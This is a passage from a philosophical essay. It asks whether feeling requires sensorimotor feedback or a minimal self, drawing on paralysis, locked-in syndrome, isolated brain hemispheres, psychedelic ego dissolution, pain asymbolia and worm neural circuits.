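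Although this theory puts valence first, it favours the sensorimotor argument, because it implies that *felt* valence requires a self. Nematodes and box jellyfish learn from good and bad outcomes, so they have valence in Bennett and colleagues' broad sense. But Bennett and colleagues hold that there is nothing it is like to be one of these animals, because they have no first-order self. They place the beginning of phenomenal consciousness at about the level of a housefly.

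They argue that experiences need something that has them all, and that the first-order self fits because it is part of everything the organism does. Their formal results describe when a learner would acquire such a marker, and their simulations test how well artificial learners generalise, communicate and build trust. Neither shows that anyone would feel the marker, or that no one could feel a state without it. They aren't entirely consistent on this point, since they say elsewhere that there is something it is like for every living system to experience the world through its body.

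It is also uncertain whether reafference gives an animal one marker for all its actions. The cricket has separate pathways for sound and wind, and whatever they have in common need not represent the cricket.

### A bad state with no boundary

An imaginary case separates these views. Suppose a network of neurons has a state that keeps causing changes in the network for as long as it lasts, and it never ends. Nothing in the network represents the boundary between the network and its surroundings, and the network does not track the effects of its own outputs. Could this state feel bad?

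| View | Could the state feel bad? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Metzinger | No | The network has no self-model |
| Bennett and colleagues | No | It has no first-order self |
| Evaluativism, tracking version | Perhaps | The state might represent harm to the network |
| Imperative theory | Perhaps | "Less of this!" does not mention a boundary |
| Thompson | Undecided | Self-maintenance could make the state bad for the network without making it felt |

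The tracking version of evaluativism has some trouble accounting for a state that never changes, because such a state doesn't track anything. A fuel gauge stuck on "empty" still indicates an empty tank, but only because someone designed it to. Similarly, the network's state could represent harm if evolution had given it that function, but it might not represent anything if the network had come together by chance last week.

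Many people will find it easy to imagine that the network is in misery. This is weak evidence, because they are probably imagining being miserable themselves, and so include their own sense of self in what they imagine.

A better test is to imagine engineers adding a model of the boundary to the network. If the network's state felt like nothing before, it is hard to see why the model would make it hurt. If the state already felt awful, the model might let the network locate the trouble or dread its return, but it would not be what made the state feel awful.

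Metzinger could reply that the state becomes awful only when the network identifies with it and can't escape it. But a network without a self-model can't escape the state either, since stepping back from a feeling requires representing oneself as distinct from it. He would have to explain why being unable to escape a feeling is bad only for a system with a self-model.

### Which subject does a pain belong to?

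Even if every pain needs a subject, something has to determine which subject it belongs to. According to step 4, sorting inputs by cause determines this. But a pain belongs to the person who feels it, whether she stubbed her own toe or someone else trod on it. A system that counted only self-caused input as its own would wrongly exclude a toothache.

Sorting self from non-self by control and prediction can also include too much in the self. People can control and predict a car, for example, but they feel nothing in it. If every circuit that cancelled self-caused input had its own subject, a singing cricket would contain at least two subjects.

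The unity of experience gives a better answer in such cases. If a woman with a toothache also has a headache, she feels the two together, and both are bad for her. If one person has the toothache and another has the headache, nobody feels both. Unity doesn't explain why there is any experience at all, and it is hard to detect in an animal that can't describe what it feels, but it directly answers which pains belong to the same subject.

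Self-maintenance is another candidate. It explains why an injury matters to an organism even before the organism feels anything, and it gives the organism a boundary. But it implies that there are too many individuals, since each cell in a woman's body also maintains itself. Thompson notes that immune systems and insect colonies may also meet the general conditions for a self-maintaining system, although we don't think of them as sentient individuals. The torturer's victim is another problem for this view, because her pain is bad for her even though her survival is not in danger.

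The defender's best reply is that the unity of experience depends on sorting self from non-self. If Merker is right, a unified view of the surroundings requires correcting for one's own movement. But a toothache, a low mood and the smell of coffee can also be parts of one experience, and a mood has no direction to correct. Bennett and colleagues come closest to filling this gap, since their first-order self is a common element that could link experiences. But it links the things an organism does, and someone who is doing nothing can have a toothache.

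## Can a being that cannot move or sense its movements still feel?

In a working sensorimotor loop, the brain issues a command, the body moves and the senses register the result. A drug, an illness or an injury can stop any one of these steps while the others continue. People who have lost part of the loop in this way provide a better test of whether feeling needs it than a person lying still with a toothache. She is a poor test because her eyes and chest still move and she could get up if she wanted to.

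### Awake but paralysed

In the 1940s some doctors thought that curare, which stops nerves from activating muscles, might also dull the mind. The American anaesthetist Scott Smith let his colleagues paralyse him with curare's active ingredient, d-tubocurarine, while they kept him breathing artificially. *The Lack of Cerebral Effects of d-Tubocurarine* (Smith and colleagues, 1947) reports that he stayed conscious, could afterwards describe what had gone on around him, and found that the drug did not relieve pain.

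Some surgical patients go through something similar by accident, when the anaesthetic is too weak but the muscle-blocking drug still works. Some remember pain, and many remember terror at being unable to move or call out. In 2014 the Fifth National Audit Project, which collected such reports in the UK and Ireland, estimated about one report for every 8,000 anaesthetics that included a muscle blocker and one for every 136,000 that did not. A patient who can move may stir as she wakes, and the anaesthetist can then give her more anaesthetic, so the difference doesn't mean that paralysis makes people conscious.

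These cases show that a person can feel pain and fear without moving, but not that she can feel without sending motor commands. Muscle blockers act where nerves meet muscles, so the brain can go on sending commands. Curtis Bell's paralysed electric fish kept sending them, and the people whose eye muscles Kornmüller paralysed apparently did too.

Locked-in syndrome is usually caused by damage to the brainstem that cuts the fibres carrying commands to almost all the muscles. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) describes patients who communicate fluently by blinking and moving their eyes up and down. Some patients lose even these movements. Bayne and colleagues think they remain conscious, and it would be strange if losing the ability to blink ended all experience, but nobody can confirm this by asking them.

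Patients who can communicate have rated their own lives. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome patients*, Bruno and colleagues (2011) invited 168 members of a French patients' association. Of the 91 who replied, 65 answered the questions about quality of life: 47 (72%) said they were happy and 18 said they were unhappy. Among all 168, the share who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if everyone who didn't answer was unhappy, to 89%, if they were all happy. People who join an association may also have more support than those who don't.

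This bias matters a great deal for judging how good life with the syndrome usually is, but much less for the question of sentience, because unhappy patients also have feelings.

### Moving without feeling the movement

Ian Waterman lost a different part of the sensorimotor loop, the feedback from his body. When he was 19, an illness destroyed the nerve fibres that had given him touch and a sense of limb position below the neck. The neurologist Jonathan Cole tells his story in *Pride and a Daily Marathon* (1991). Waterman's muscles still worked, but at first he could not control them. He gradually learned to move by watching his limbs and concentrating on them, and he could fall over if the lights went out.

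The thinner fibres that carry pain and temperature survived, so he could still feel pain. His case shows that pain doesn't require a felt sense of where the body is. But much of the sensorimotor loop was still in place, because he commanded his movements, saw their results and corrected them.

### Dreams, ketamine and damaged nerves

Bayne and colleagues describe how, during dreams, chemical changes in the sleeping brain stop most sensory signals from reaching the cortex and inhibit the neurons that drive the muscles. But the motor system stays active. In one sleep disorder this inhibition fails, and people punch or kick in ways that match what they were dreaming. Lucid dreamers, who know they are dreaming, have also shown activity in motor areas of the cortex when they clenched a fist in a dream, although only a couple of people have done this in a scanner.

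Dreams also suggest that a being can feel without correctly sorting its inputs into those it causes and those it doesn't. A dreamer's own brain produces the monster that chases her, yet the monster seems to come from outside. She is mistaken about the source of nearly everything she experiences, but this doesn't weaken her fear. A defender could say that the dreaming brain still simulates a body in a world and sorts the simulated inputs. That may be true, but sorting would then mean that some things *seem* self-caused, whether or not they are.

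According to Bayne and colleagues, certain doses of the anaesthetic ketamine block signals from both the outside world and inside the body, allowing surgeons to operate. Patients do not respond, but some have vivid and occasionally terrifying experiences.

In severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, an inflammation of the nerves, a patient may lose all movement and most sensation, and can look brain-dead. Brain scans show no damage, and electrical recordings show normal waking activity or slight slowing. Many patients are confused afterwards and remember little, but some recall being vividly conscious, in an altered state, while completely paralysed.

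| Case | Commands to move | Movement | Sensing of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle-blocking drug | Continue | None | Continues |
| Locked-in syndrome | Probably continue | Eyes only, or none | Usually continues |
| Ian Waterman | Continue | Continues | Below the neck, mainly pain and temperature |
| Dreaming | Continue | Mostly blocked | Greatly reduced |
| Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome | Probably continue | None | Greatly reduced |

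The strongest reading of "sentience requires feedback" is that the feedback loop must run at every moment of feeling. A fully paralysed person can still feel but can't change what she senses by moving, so this reading is false unless something other than movement completes the loop.

### Can an internal loop take over?

Vallortigara asks whether his own theory implies that locked-in patients would fail to smell a rose. He answers that the bodily reaction has become "privatised", acting first on the incoming sensory nerves and later only within a circuit inside the brain. He gives the same answer for mental imagery, where there is no stimulus to react to. He also adopts the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson's idea that thoughts are a kind of motor action.

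Part of this reply is testable. If an efference copy has to branch off from a command that would move a muscle unless blocked, the theory predicts that a person stops feeling when such commands cease. Researchers could look for these commands in paralysed people, and evidence that feeling continues without them would count against the theory.

The reply becomes untestable if any internal response to a stimulus counts as a motor command. A brain that feels pain must respond to the injury somehow, so no one could ever find a case of feeling without a "command", and the theory would no longer be about movement. Counting thoughts as actions makes the theory almost as hard to test, unless there is some independent way to identify the motor part of a thought.

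Even the testable version drops the requirement for sensory feedback, because a motor command and its copy are only the outgoing half of the loop. If they are enough, then feeling requires motor signals inside the brain, but the creature's actions don't have to change what it senses.

A defender of the view that feeling requires sensorimotor feedback could argue that feedback loops through the internal organs are enough. When blood pressure rises, for example, receptors in the arteries signal the brainstem, which slows the heart and brings the pressure back down. This loop keeps running in a locked-in patient. The defender must then predict that a person cut off from her organs as well as her muscles would feel nothing.

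Ketamine provides some evidence against that prediction, since patients can have terrifying experiences while the drug blocks signals from inside the body. The evidence isn't decisive, because the drug may block these signals from reaching the cortex while the brainstem continues to regulate the heart. A defender who relies on this possibility has to explain why the patient would need a reflex she cannot feel in order to feel anything else. The reply also fails if its defender keeps appealing to smaller and smaller feedback loops. Every living neuron regulates its own chemistry in response to changes it helps to cause, so no living brain could lack a loop of that kind.

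The defender's remaining option is to argue that movement built a capacity to feel that can outlast the sensorimotor loop. This developmental reading fits every case in the table, because Smith, Waterman and the patients had all moved normally for years before they lost part of the loop. But because they all had that history, none of these cases supports the reading over the view that movement never mattered.

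### Movement before birth

Even a baby born paralysed may have moved in the womb. *Sensorimotor foundations of self-consciousness in utero* (Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica, 2024) reviews evidence that human movement begins very early and soon becomes anticipatory. Ultrasound shows an embryo bending its head or rump sideways at 7 weeks and 2 days of gestation. Between 14 and 22 weeks, a fetus begins to move its hand more slowly when it touches its eye than when it touches its mouth. Fetuses at first tend to open their mouths after a hand has touched them, but from about 19 weeks some open their mouths before the hand arrives.

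These movements fit the idea that a fetus learns what its own actions will do. A fetus also spends a lot of time touching the edge of the part of its forehead that has nerves. As the nerves grow, this edge moves, and the touching moves with it. A touch on the side with nerves produces a sensation in both the hand and the forehead, while a touch on the other side produces one only in the hand. Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica interpret this as a fetus testing the boundary between self and other.

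Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica also describe fetuses of 18 weeks as moving with "prospective awareness" of the results. The observations are better evidence that the movements are prospective than that the fetuses are aware. An electric fish needs only a small circuit to learn to predict the effects of its own pulse. A fetus that slows its hand near its eye is suiting the movement to the target, but it could do this through a learned prediction or an inherited pattern of movement, and neither has to involve experience. They accept that researchers have yet to establish the link between these early abilities and subjective experience.

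The order of events is also weak evidence. Movement starts more than four months before 25 to 28 weeks, the age at which studies have found responses to sound in the cortex. If feeling depends on the cortex, movement probably comes before feeling. But this order doesn't show that movement helps produce feeling, since the heart starts beating even earlier.

A child who had never moved would be a much better test of the developmental reading. In the rare conditions known as fetal akinesia, a fetus moves very little or not at all. Many of these babies die around the time of birth, and the cause often lies in the muscles or nerves, so the brain may have sent commands that had no effect. If such a child clearly felt pain, that would count against a developmental reading that requires actual movement, but one that requires only commands could still be true.

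### Islands of awareness

Bayne and colleagues ask whether consciousness could occur in brain tissue with no connections to a body or the outside world. They call this an *island of awareness*, meaning a stream of experience that isn't shaped by sensory input and can't be expressed through movement. They consider whether one might exist in half a brain that surgeons have disconnected, a whole brain kept alive outside the body, or brain tissue grown in a laboratory.

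The disconnected half-brain is produced by *hemispherotomy*, an operation for severe epilepsy. Surgeons cut the connections between the damaged hemisphere and the rest of the brain but leave the hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply. The patient remains conscious and talks, walks and learns with the other hemisphere. If the isolated half also has experiences, the patient can't report them because they aren't part of her own experience.

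The first scans showed more organisation in the isolated tissue than researchers had expected. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) reports on two young patients. The isolated hemisphere still had networks of regions whose activity rose and fell together. A computer classifier matched the pattern of these networks to that of patients in a minimally conscious state.

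Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy. They looked for the *default-mode network*, a set of regions that becomes more active when people daydream, remember or think about themselves. In the eight people whose isolated hemisphere was intact enough to analyse, the network's regions were still active together. However, activity in this network normally rises as activity in other areas falls, and vice versa, and this pattern was partly lost. Bauer and colleagues take this to suggest that any consciousness in the isolated hemisphere would be reduced.

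They regard the network as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. It can persist in coma, deep sleep and general anaesthesia. Even its necessity is doubtful, because it can break down during vivid psychedelic experiences. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) make both points in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, and they measured the brain's electrical activity instead.

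They compared recordings from 10 awake children before surgery and 7 to 35 months after it. Seven had a whole hemisphere disconnected, and three had a large part of one disconnected. The main measure was the *spectral exponent*, which describes how quickly the power of brain waves falls as their frequency rises. It is the β in power ∝ f^β, where f is the frequency, so doubling the frequency divides the power by 4 when β = −2 and by 8 when β = −3. A more negative exponent therefore means slow waves make up more of the activity, as they do in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics.

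After surgery, the exponent of the isolated cortex became more negative in all 10 children. Its average was between a comparison group's values for the second stage of sleep and the third, which is the deepest. The other hemisphere's exponent stayed close to waking values. But the isolated cortex's activity differed from that of normal sleep. Its slow waves were smaller and longer, and it lacked *spindles*, short bursts of activity that depend on the thalamus.

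Colombo and colleagues cautiously conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. When researchers wake people from non-REM sleep, the sleepers report no experience in only 22% to 50% of cases, depending on the study. In one survey, the figure for the deepest stage was about 70%. Some people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have strong slow waves while awake and conscious. So the recordings make an island of awareness less likely but don't rule one out.

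### What the isolated cortex is missing

The operation cuts both the sensorimotor pathways and the input from the brainstem and thalamus that normally keeps the cortex awake. Either loss could explain why the cortex seems to have fallen into something like dreamless sleep, so a defender of the loop can't count the result as clear support.

The second loss explains the slow waves better. The healthy hemisphere also lost its connections to the opposite side, but it kept its input from below and did not slow significantly. Slow waves also appear in animals when researchers isolate small pieces of cortex. In the work Bayne and colleagues describe, pieces of 10 by 6 millimetres produced a burst of activity only about every 10 to 30 seconds, while pieces of 30 by 20 millimetres settled into a rhythm of about one wave per second.

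Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome removes nearly all traffic between brain and body but leaves the brainstem and thalamus connected to the cortex. Patients can have normal waking brain activity, at least at first, and some remember being conscious. The comparison is imperfect because the disconnection is temporary and some sensation survives. Still, it suggests that the cortex depends more on being kept awake by the brainstem and thalamus than on exchanging signals with the body.

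Researchers have not settled what that dependence means for consciousness. Bayne and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. The lower structures might merely switch the cortex on, in which case electrical or chemical stimulation might do the same job. Or their activity might be part of what consciousness consists of, in which case no substitute would work. Merker's theory supports the second, since it locates the central model of body and world in the upper brainstem. On his view, an isolated hemisphere would lack consciousness even if its cortex could be roused, because it would have lost that model.

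Stimulating isolated cortex until it showed waking activity could help decide between these views, but it might also create someone who could suffer and with whom nobody could communicate. The *perturbational complexity index* would be a less intrusive test. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measure the complexity of the electrical response. Bauer et al. and Colombo et al. both recommend using such pulses on isolated hemispheres.

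*Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, a reply to Bayne and colleagues, discusses the assumption that a measure of complexity could by itself detect experience in an isolated system. Researchers can check such a measure only in people who can report their experiences, at the time or later. Those people all have brains with working connections to a body, so applying the measure to an isolated system assumes that these connections make no difference. Anyone who thinks experience requires a sensorimotor loop would reject that assumption. A high score also wouldn't show whether an experience feels good, bad or neutral, because it reflects only how complex the system's response is.

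A clearly conscious hemisphere would show that consciousness doesn't require a current loop through the muscles or internal organs, but it wouldn't refute every version of the sensorimotor view. The isolated tissue may include motor areas, which could still send copies of commands to nearby sensory areas. The hemisphere also developed in a body that moved, so it can't test the developmental version. Theodor Rüber, one of the researchers who scanned these patients, said in Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* (2026) that any experience there would perhaps feel like dreaming.

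The same applies to whole brains outside the body. Bayne and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the brains of pigs up to four hours after death and restored circulation and some cell functions for several hours. Neurons showed spontaneous activity at their connections, but the researchers found no sign of coordinated activity across the brain. However, they had pumped in a fluid containing a substance that suppresses neural activity, so we can infer little from this result about what such a brain could do. A pig's brain would also have controlled a moving body for most of its existence.

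Only laboratory-grown tissue has no such history. *Cerebral organoids* are small structures that grow from human stem cells and develop some features of an early brain. Some have produced electrical waves that resemble those of premature babies in rhythm, but organoids lack the overall layout of a brain. Scientific American reports that most scientists do not think organoids are close to consciousness.

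If an organoid came to feel pain without ever having had a body, the developmental reading would be false. The evolutionary reading, on which sentience arose only in lineages of moving animals, could still be true, because the organoid's cells would carry the genes of a species whose ancestors moved.

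## Does feeling survive the loss of the sense of self?

Some people lose much of their sense of self when they take psychedelic drugs or meditate deeply, even though their brains stay connected to their bodies. This also happens in depersonalisation, a condition in which people feel detached from their own experiences. Many describe such episodes as blissful or terrifying. If an experience can feel good or bad after the minimal self has gone, step 4 is false, because it identifies the subject of that experience with the minimal self that sorting is supposed to create.

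A report would have to show both that the experience felt good or bad and that the minimal self was missing. Most reports are much clearer about the feeling than about whether the minimal self was missing.

### Losing a life story or losing a body

Researchers call the loss of the sense of self under drugs *ego dissolution*, and they usually measure it by asking people to rate statements afterwards. In *Ego-Dissolution and Psychedelics*, Nour and colleagues (2016) validated a questionnaire with eight statements, such as "I lost all sense of ego". People rate each one from 0 (no more than usual) to 100 (completely). Many brain-imaging studies have used only one statement, about the disintegration of the self or ego.

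Neither method distinguishes loss of the *narrative* self from loss of the *embodied* self, a distinction made by the philosopher Raphaël Millière. The narrative self consists of a person's thoughts about herself and her ability to revisit her past or imagine her future. The embodied self consists of her awareness of her body and her sense that it is hers and that she is somewhere. *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness*, a 2018 paper by Millière and four colleagues, concludes that there is no such thing as ego dissolution in absolute terms.

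Someone who forgot her name and her plans but still felt a pain in her foot would have lost only the narrative self, which the argument doesn't require. Losing the embodied self matters more to the argument, because the defender's minimal self belongs to a body that senses and acts.

According to *Unifying Theories of Psychedelic Drug Effects*, psychedelics can have effects ranging from a slight softening of the ego to its complete dissolution, which is more likely at higher doses. Philosophers have argued most about 5-MeO-DMT, a fast-acting psychedelic. In *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*, Day and Zahavi (2026) analysed 411 written reports of its effects, nearly all from the website Erowid, and found that 223 of them (54%) described ego dissolution. They also counted specific changes, several of which could appear in the same report.

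| Change described | Share of the 411 reports |
|---|---|
| Loss of thoughts about oneself or of personal identity | 5.6% |
| Loss of the sense of owning or controlling one's thoughts | 2.2% |
| Loss of one's place in space or time | 15.6% |
| Loss of the sense of owning or controlling one's body | 9.5% |
| Extreme dissolution, with almost nothing of the self left | 16.8% |
| A stronger or larger sense of self | 12.9% |

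These figures can't show how often the drug has such effects, because people chose whether to write a report. Nobody checked the doses, and 100 of the reports involved other drugs as well. In a clinical study that Day and Zahavi cite, people given high doses generally kept a sense of self, and only a few reported losing it completely.

### Who was terrified?

The most quoted report comes from the journalist Michael Pollan, who wrote that "the terror didn't disappear with the extinction of my 'I'." The philosopher Chris Letheby accepts this report as accurate. He holds that most experiences are given to someone in a first-personal way, but that some on 5-MeO-DMT are not. If he is right, Pollan's terror is a counterexample to step 3, because it felt bad without feeling bad *to* anyone.

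Day and Zahavi think Letheby has misread Pollan. Elsewhere in his account, Pollan describes the ego as an "inner neurotic who insists on running the mental show". A person could lose that and still be the subject of an experience. Day and Zahavi propose that extreme dissolution removes nearly everything people use to identify themselves, including name, body, place and control. In their view, the experience is still present to someone, but she can no longer tell who she is. They compare this to waking in a dark room with total amnesia, unable to move.

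One of their reasons is that nobody could respond with terror unless the experience mattered to someone. But that is very close to step 3, so a defender who interprets the reports this way can't then use them as evidence for step 3. They also rely on Zahavi's view that every experience is first-personal, and conclude that looking for exceptions is misguided. If so, no report could count for or against step 3.

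Their interpretation defends step 3 but does little to support step 4. The subject that remains after extreme dissolution has no felt body, location or control, so it is unclear why distinguishing self-caused input from outside input would make it a subject. Millière now also accepts that all conscious states have this bare first-personal character, but he prefers not to call it a self. He therefore disagrees with Day and Zahavi mostly about terminology, whereas Letheby disagrees with them about what the experience was like.

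### Remembering that nobody was there

A person who reports an experience without a self has to remember it as something that happened to her. The memory may connect the episode to her only when she recalls it. She may also have had a sense of self throughout that her memory failed to record. She would then have no memory of a self, which is different from remembering that there was none. One Erowid writer said of losing the ego, "I only remember it as a pale fact, not a reality."

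The wording of these reports is also ambiguous. "There was no me" can mean that someone forgot who she was, that she felt no boundary between herself and the world, or that the experience had no subject. Someone can lose the boundary without losing the self. One writer, for example, described being immersed in a world that consisted entirely of their own ego.

The loss of a felt boundary also doesn't show that the nervous system has stopped sorting its inputs. Efference copies operate without our noticing them. If those for eye movements failed, the room should seem to jump with every glance, as it did for the people whose eye muscles Kornmüller paralysed, but someone lying still with her eyes closed would give little sign of whether they had failed. A defender of the argument can therefore accept that the *feeling* of being a self disappeared and still maintain that the sorting that constitutes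 a minimal self continued. This reply reconciles step 4 with the reports, but it implies that a person can have a minimal self without any sense of having one. The argument began with a different notion of the minimal self, the pre-reflective sense of being a subject.

### Awareness and little else

Another problem with drug reports is that intoxicated people may be too confused to observe their experience well. Experienced meditators can be calm and sober. *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)* (Gamma and Metzinger, 2021) reports an online survey of meditators about experiences of "pure awareness". They answered 92 questions by marking a point on a line. The survey received 3,627 responses between January and March 2020, of which 1,403 were usable. The median age was 52, and 77% meditated regularly. About 84% did not regularly use psychoactive substances, so drugs are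 unlikely to explain most of the answers.

The researchers used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. It can show whether people who report one feature of the experience, such as silence, usually report another, such as peace, but it can't show whether a self was absent or merely unnoticed. The participants were volunteers who reported their experiences from memory, and most practised Vipassana or Zen, Buddhist traditions in which they may have learned to describe experience as selfless.

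An experience of pure awareness would be evidence against step 4 only if it felt good or bad. A peaceful experience with no minimal self, for example, would be a counterexample. A wholly neutral one would show that consciousness doesn't need a minimal self, but it wouldn't affect the argument about sentience.

### Deane's account of ego dissolution

The philosopher George Deane explains consciousness in terms of a self-model, so ego dissolution looks like a counterexample to his theory. *Consciousness in active inference* starts from the idea that a brain predicts the states its body needs to be in, such as a normal temperature, and acts to make those predictions come true. The brain estimates how well each course of action would meet the body's needs and how much it would reveal about the world. It must also estimate how far it can rely on its model of what its actions will do. Deane calls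 this last estimate *subjective valuation*, and he thinks it underlies all consciousness.

In a common version of active inference, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^(−γG), where G is the action's expected free energy and γ is the brain's confidence in its model. Actions with lower G are better. If two actions have G values of 1 and 2, the brain chooses the better one about 98% of the time when γ is 4 and about 73% of the time when γ is 1. When γ is 0, all actions are equally likely, and none seems more worth doing than another.

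In Deane's theory, the brain makes such estimates at many levels, from how well it can control a hand to how well the person can expect to cope in general. The theory also uses these estimates to explain feelings. For example, someone learning a difficult piano piece expects to improve at a certain rate. If she improves more slowly, she loses confidence in what she is doing, feels bad, and has a reason to try something else.

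Deane explains ego dissolution as a failure of sensory attenuation. He adopts Robin Carhart-Harris and Karl Friston's theory that psychedelics weaken the brain's high-level expectations. Input that those expectations would have explained becomes surprising. The results of actions, including mental actions, become so unpredictable that the brain stops treating itself as their cause, and the person feels her self dissolve.

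But the brain still evaluates how things are going, so feeling continues. It can even become blissful, because unmet needs count for less and stop causing distress, while the vivid sensory input seems full of valuable information. So Deane can say that the part of the self-model responsible for consciousness has survived. He accepts that some people won't call this part self-consciousness. On their definition, his theory doesn't require self-consciousness, so selfless experiences can't refute it.

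This answer saves Deane's theory but weakens the argument for the loop. If he is right, terror or bliss persists even when the brain largely stops sorting what it causes from what the world causes, which threatens the chain from step 2 to step 4. He explicitly allows that psychedelic states may involve feeling without the sensorimotor side of consciousness. A defender of the argument could reply that only the higher levels fail while simpler predictions continue, and that the brain can evaluate its control only if it has a model of what its actions do. But a brain could have built that model earlier, so the second reply supports the developmental reading rather than a need for sorting at every moment.

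Researchers could test the explanation with the force-matching task, using psychedelic doses low enough for people to do it. If those who reported the most ego dissolution still felt their own touch as weaker, as people normally do, that would count against the proposed mechanism. Researchers could also test it with other drugs. Millière (2017), in *Looking for the Self*, found questionnaire evidence also linking ego dissolution to dissociative anaesthetics and to drugs that activate the kappa opioid receptor. These drugs act on different receptors from psychedelics, so Deane would need to show that they disturb the same predictions.

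A conscious experience that felt neither good nor bad would count against his broader claim that feeling is the most basic part of consciousness. But people who describe an experience as neutral may have overlooked a faint feeling, so their reports alone could hardly show that the experience had no feeling.

### Feelings from the outside

Depersonalisation is much more common than total ego dissolution. *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain* (Duval and Klein, 2025) cites estimates that as many as 70% of people have at least one episode. *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience. An Interoceptive Active Inference Account* (Gerrans, 2020) quotes a patient who felt anger only "from the outside, by its physiological reactions". Another watched her hand write without feeling that she was telling it to.

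These people may feel little anger or joy and still be distressed by their condition. This makes depersonalisation a poor example of a general loss of valence, although *The ego in psychedelic drug action* notes that how much discomfort people feel varies. The distress could threaten step 4 if the minimal self were the same as the sense of ownership, because an experience that didn't feel like the person's own would still feel bad. But patients usually say that it is *as if* the experience belonged to someone else, while knowing that they are the ones having it and wanting it to stop.

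Deane thinks that in depersonalisation the brain infers that it has lost control in every context, so the person no longer feels drawn to act and the world looks flat. In meditation, he thinks, people gain control over how much their needs affect them. An itch normally makes scratching seem urgent, but a meditator who keeps returning her attention to her breath can learn to make it less urgent. Deane's theory uses a loss of control to explain the flatness of depersonalisation, but a loss of control also accompanies the ecstasy of ego dissolution. The theory can explain this difference, since needs affect people less in ego dissolution, but it could fit any result unless researchers can measure how much needs affect a person separately from what the person feels.

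### Pain that doesn't seem to matter

If a pain could stop being bad because it no longer felt like the person's own, this would support a link between valence and the self. Pain asymbolia may be such a case. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first patient in 1928. She barely reacted when pricked, pinched or hit with hard objects, and never tried to avoid the examiner. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six more patients, who could recognise painful stimuli but showed no distress or an inappropriate emotional response. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about 30.

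The philosopher Nikola Grahek concluded that pain has a sensory part and an emotional part, and that people with pain asymbolia have only the sensory part. On his view, the condition shows that pain can occur without being unpleasant, but it reveals little about the self.

Klein's *What pain asymbolia really shows* argues instead that the patients have lost a general capacity to care about the integrity of their bodies. This reading fits their indifference to other dangers. *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* (Klein and Duval, 2023) includes loud noises and oncoming trucks among these dangers. None of Berthier's six patients reacted normally to threatening gestures, and five did not react to verbal threats. But brain damage often affects neighbouring regions with different functions, so the patients' indifference to pain and their indifference to other dangers might have separate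 causes.

Klein thinks the pain itself is unchanged but the patient's relation to it has changed. If the pain is still unpleasant and the patient merely fails to respond, unpleasantness can survive the loss of concern for one's body. If the pain is no longer unpleasant, unpleasantness may depend on that concern, as Bain suggests. The patients' lack of distress makes the second possibility more likely. But this would link valence to concern for the body, not to the sorting in step 2.

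Gerrans has defended two versions of Klein's suggestion that asymbolia is "depersonalization for pain". In 2020 he proposed that low activity in the anterior insula, a brain region involved in emotion, prevents the distress that the brain expects, so the pain feels as if it belongs to someone else. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* (Gerrans, 2024) argues for an earlier fault, in which damage to the posterior insula, which combines basic signals about the body, keeps the pain signal out of the brain's model of the bodily self. Because the brain doesn't treat the injury as its own body's, it never gives the signal any emotional importance.

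He made the change because asymbolia seems to follow damage to the posterior insula, while researchers have linked general depersonalisation to the anterior part. The two versions have opposite implications for step 4. In the earlier version, the pain feels alien *because* it doesn't feel bad, so the sense of ownership depends on valence. In the later one, the pain doesn't feel bad because the brain fails to assign it to the self. Only the later version suggests that valence needs a self, and that self is a model of the body. Neither Klein nor Gerrans proposes that the patients mistake a doctor's pinprick for their own action.

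The evidence for all these views is weak. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* reports that nobody had replicated Berthier's finding, and that his patients' injuries often extended beyond the insula. It also describes a patient who could still feel the emotional side of pain despite damage to the insula and other emotional regions in both hemispheres. This counts against both versions of Gerrans's explanation, though other regions may have taken over the role of the damaged ones.

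It is also uncertain whether the patients feel pain. In *Pain asymbolia is not pain*, Griffith and Kind (2024) reject the usual assumption that they do. Two patients insisted that a pinprick didn't hurt even when it drew blood, and many had language problems that make their answers hard to interpret. Duval and Klein reply that some patients without language problems do call their experiences pain, and that those who never do may have been misdiagnosed. Their reply is reasonable, but it leaves even fewer cases to study. If the patients feel no pain, asymbolia can't show what makes pain unpleasant.

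Reports from people on morphine provide more evidence, though it is imperfect. Some say that they still have their pain but it no longer bothers them. If they also say that the pain is *theirs*, then a lack of distress is not enough to make a pain feel alien, which counts against Gerrans's 2020 version. The 2024 version would have a different problem if someone disowned a feeling but still suffered from it, as Frith's patient who reported injected unhappiness may have done.

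## Which animals and machines would meet the condition?

People who lose their movement or their sense of self can often describe the episode afterwards. A worm or a robot can't, so judging whether it feels anything requires a condition that researchers can check without its report. Bidirectional sensorimotor feedback looks promising because researchers can trace it in a circuit. But theories that link consciousness to action already imply conflicting answers about whether *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, is conscious.

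### A worm that keeps track of its own movement

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long, moves towards temperatures it prefers. A temperature-sensing neuron passes its signal to an interneuron called AIY. Ji, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2021), in *Corollary discharge promotes a sustained motor state in a neural circuit*, recorded from this circuit while worms moved about. AIY's activity reflected both the temperature and the worm's movement, and the movement signal came from the motor circuit. When the researchers removed a neuron that this signal depends on, AIY's activity no longer reflected the worm's movement, and the worms were less able to keep moving forward.

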